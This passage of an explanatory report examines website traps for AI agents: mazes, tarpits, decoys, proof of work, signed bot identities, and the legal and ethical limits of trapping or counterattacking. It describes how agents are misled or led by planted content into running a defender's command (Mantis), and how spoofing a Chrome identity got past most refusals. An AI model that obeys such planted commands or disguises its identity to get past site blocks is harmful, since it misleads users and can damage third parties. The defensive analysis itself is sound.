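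### When most of the trapped agents are harmless

Even an accurate trap can catch mostly harmless agents if few visitors are hostile. In a made-up example, 10,000 agents visit a website each day and 20 of them are hostile. A trap that catches 95% of the hostile agents and 1% of the rest would catch 19 hostile agents and about 100 harmless ones, so 84% of the agents caught would be harmless.

| Share of harmless agents caught | Harmless agents caught per day | Hostile agents caught per day | Harmless share of those trapped |
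|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 250 | 19 | 93% |
| 1% | 100 | 19 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The financial damage depends on how long each agent stays. If every agent stayed for the 100 steps in the earlier folder-tree example, at a cost of $3.05 each on Opus 5.5, users of the harmless agents would lose about $305 a day and users of the hostile ones $58. If the harmless agents left after five steps, their users would lose about $7 in total. A trap that harmless agents can leave easily may do little financial harm even when it catches many of them, although their users may still get wrong answers.

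Showing that a trap is accurate enough takes many tests. The "Gingerbread House" never confirmed a harmless crawler as an attacker in 117 runs, but a true error rate of 2.5%, as in the first row of the table, could still produce that result. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a mistake, and those runs would have to include the kinds of harmless agent that actually visit the site.

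A defender could wait until a visitor touches two traps before acting. In the example, this would catch 18 hostile agents and only one harmless agent a day if the two errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent in practice, because an assistant that follows one hidden link is likely to follow the next.

The share of hostile visitors also depends on where the trap is. A public home page gets all sorts of agents, while a fake password deep inside a company's cloud account should attract only intruders, testers and the company's own software. A trap that is a poor choice for the home page can therefore be a good one for the cloud account.

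### Waiting for a hostile act

Mantis starts wasting an agent's effort only after the agent has broken into a decoy service. This spares most crawlers and any assistant that is just reading a page, but not authorised testers, whose job is to break in.

The Sophos data show that a hostile act is hard to define inside a company, where a developer's assistant may decrypt passwords in its ordinary work. The rule can also miss real intruders, because someone who logs in with a stolen password and copies files may do nothing that looks like an attack.

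### Hidden links and robots.txt

A website owner can hide the entrance to a maze from people and use robots.txt to forbid crawlers from entering, so that in theory only programs that ignore the rules get in. Cloudflare also limits its hidden links to suspected scrapers. But AI assistants often read a page's code rather than how it looks on screen, so a link that people can't see may look ordinary to an assistant.

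Ignoring robots.txt is also weak evidence of bad intent. Kim and colleagues tested a robots.txt file that denied most bots access to every page. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot obeyed it completely. Slack's image fetcher and the link-preview tools for Microsoft and Skype didn't obey it at all, though such tools usually fetch a page because a person has shared a link to it.

A crawler may also be using an old copy of robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. An owner who opens a maze on the day the rule appears could trap crawlers that would have obeyed it, so it makes sense to publish the rule several weeks earlier. Attackers can also read the file and use it to avoid the maze.

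### Placing traps off the usual path

Some traps are in places a visitor with a narrow task has no reason to go, such as the deeper pages of Cloudflare's maze or Tracebit's fake entries in a password store. An assistant that fetches one page will rarely reach them.

This protects harmless agents only if their tasks are narrow. Archive crawlers, security testers and a company's inventory software all search widely by design. A defender can give its own agents a list of decoys to avoid, but an intruder who takes over one of those agents may also get the list.

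### Signed identities

Websites would make fewer mistakes if a harmless agent could prove who operates it. A name isn't proof, since anyone can claim to be Googlebot. Some companies publish the internet addresses their agents use, which already makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real fetcher, which comes from a published address, received 77% of them.

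*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that identifies agents by a digital signature instead of an internet address. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. It can then let agents from operators it trusts past its traps. Operators don't need to own a block of internet addresses, which is expensive.

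The signature shows only that somebody with the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An attacker can set up a new web address with new keys, and a criminal could direct a well-known company's signed agent to explore a target. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how sites could set terms for agents, Web Bot Auth still lacks a standard way to express what an agent may do on somebody else's behalf.

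Thieves can also misuse a genuine identity. The simplest signature covers only the website's name, so anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse its signature for other pages on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It provides no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its web address, but each website will accept the key until the site's own copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

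Checking signatures can also expose a website to tarpits. The visitor chooses the address from which the website fetches the key, so a hostile visitor could keep the website waiting by making that address respond extremely slowly. Meunier and Major recommend a strict time limit for fetching the key.

Some harmless agents will never have a trusted identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible "two-tiered web" in which known agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. That could exclude small developers, researchers and people who want privacy. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, so a site that traps all unsigned visitors is not detecting hostile agents. Trapping them also gives honest operators a reason to hide what their agents are. Chen and colleagues ran a program from a university network under AI names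 and found that 61% of the refusals it met disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome.

### Slow devices and wasted energy

Proof of work delays everyone who encounters it, whether or not they are mistaken for an attacker. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* notes that proof of work requires no personal data and no action from the user, an advantage over picture puzzles. But the waiting time depends on the device. If a computer's browser solves an Anubis challenge in 2.1 seconds, a phone five times slower will take 10.5 seconds on average. Because the number of attempts needed is random, about one such phone in 20 will take more than half a minute.

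Nobody appears to have measured the total energy that tarpits and proof of work use, but figures from git.kernel.org allow a rough estimate for Anubis. If a busy processor core uses ten watts, Anubis saves the site about 6.7 kilowatt-hours a day by turning away about four million requests that would each take 0.6 seconds of processor time. If each of the two million requests that get through required a new challenge, visitors would use 11.7 kilowatt-hours a day to solve the challenges in browsers, or 0.1 with compiled programs. Anubis could therefore raise or lower total energy use, depending mostly on the crawlers' software.

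A maze can save its owner energy, as Iocaine did on the home code server, but nobody measured how much the crawlers used. A trapped AI agent uses energy in a data centre. The $3.05 run is unlikely to have used more than 30 kilowatt-hours, since that much electricity would cost about $3 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and it probably used far less.

### Delaying a visitor and acting on its machine

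American and British law treat a slow or misleading reply very differently from a command that runs on somebody else's computer. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a tarpit under the main computer crime laws, so the legal status of ordinary traps has to be judged by analogy.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending a program, information, code or command that intentionally causes unauthorised damage to one. It defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. An endless folder tree doesn't fit these bans well, because the agent requests every listing and its machine continues to work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law's definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files, whereas money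 spent on tokens looks more like an ordinary business loss.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves more room for doubt. It covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer or program, even temporarily, and can also cover reckless ones. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receive ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that an agent's operator likewise consents to normal replies but not to replies designed to exhaust the agent. The analogy is weak because an agent requests each page and can stop, whereas Lennon's former employer hadn't requested the emails.

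Acting on the visitor's machine is much riskier. Pasquini and colleagues describe how Mantis's active mode leads an agent to compromise the attacker's computer. The agent runs the command, but the defender wrote it and gains access the computer's owner never authorised. Nagy's code that froze Chrome also interfered directly with the visitor's machine. Neither Act was written with a general exception for private defenders who strike back. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some forms of retaliation, but they did not pass.

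There is also a practical reason for this line, because an intruder's agent may be running on a hijacked computer or in a stolen cloud account, and a counterattack could damage another victim. In the invented example, a defender who struck back at every trapped visitor would attack 100 harmless agents a day along with 19 hostile ones.

### What a site owes an agent that ignores its rules

Many site owners think they owe such an agent nothing, because they pay for the server, the agent's operator could have read robots.txt, and the agent can leave at any time. Where ordinary blocking has failed, a maze may be the only way to keep a small site open.

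But the user affected may never have seen the rules, and someone who asks an assistant about a website doesn't choose how it fetches the page. If the site openly refuses the request, the assistant can at least report that it couldn't read the page, but if the site serves a convincing fake, neither the assistant nor the user has a chance to notice the problem. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that search engines, the Internet Archive and scientific research all rely on scrapers, though it accepts that careless ones can raise a site's costs and slow it down.

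The rules are also a weak basis for punishment. Robots.txt is voluntary, and in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) a US appeals court held that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't count as access without authorisation. Many owners have never stated any rules. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% of the 203 professional artists surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, although many wanted to use it once they knew about it. An agent that visits such an artist's site breaks no stated rule, even if the artist would object.

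An owner could take both arguments seriously by refusing visitors openly at first and sending them into a maze only if they return in disguise. Someone using an assistant would then usually get an honest refusal. But Nagy found that an open refusal can bring crawlers back in greater numbers.
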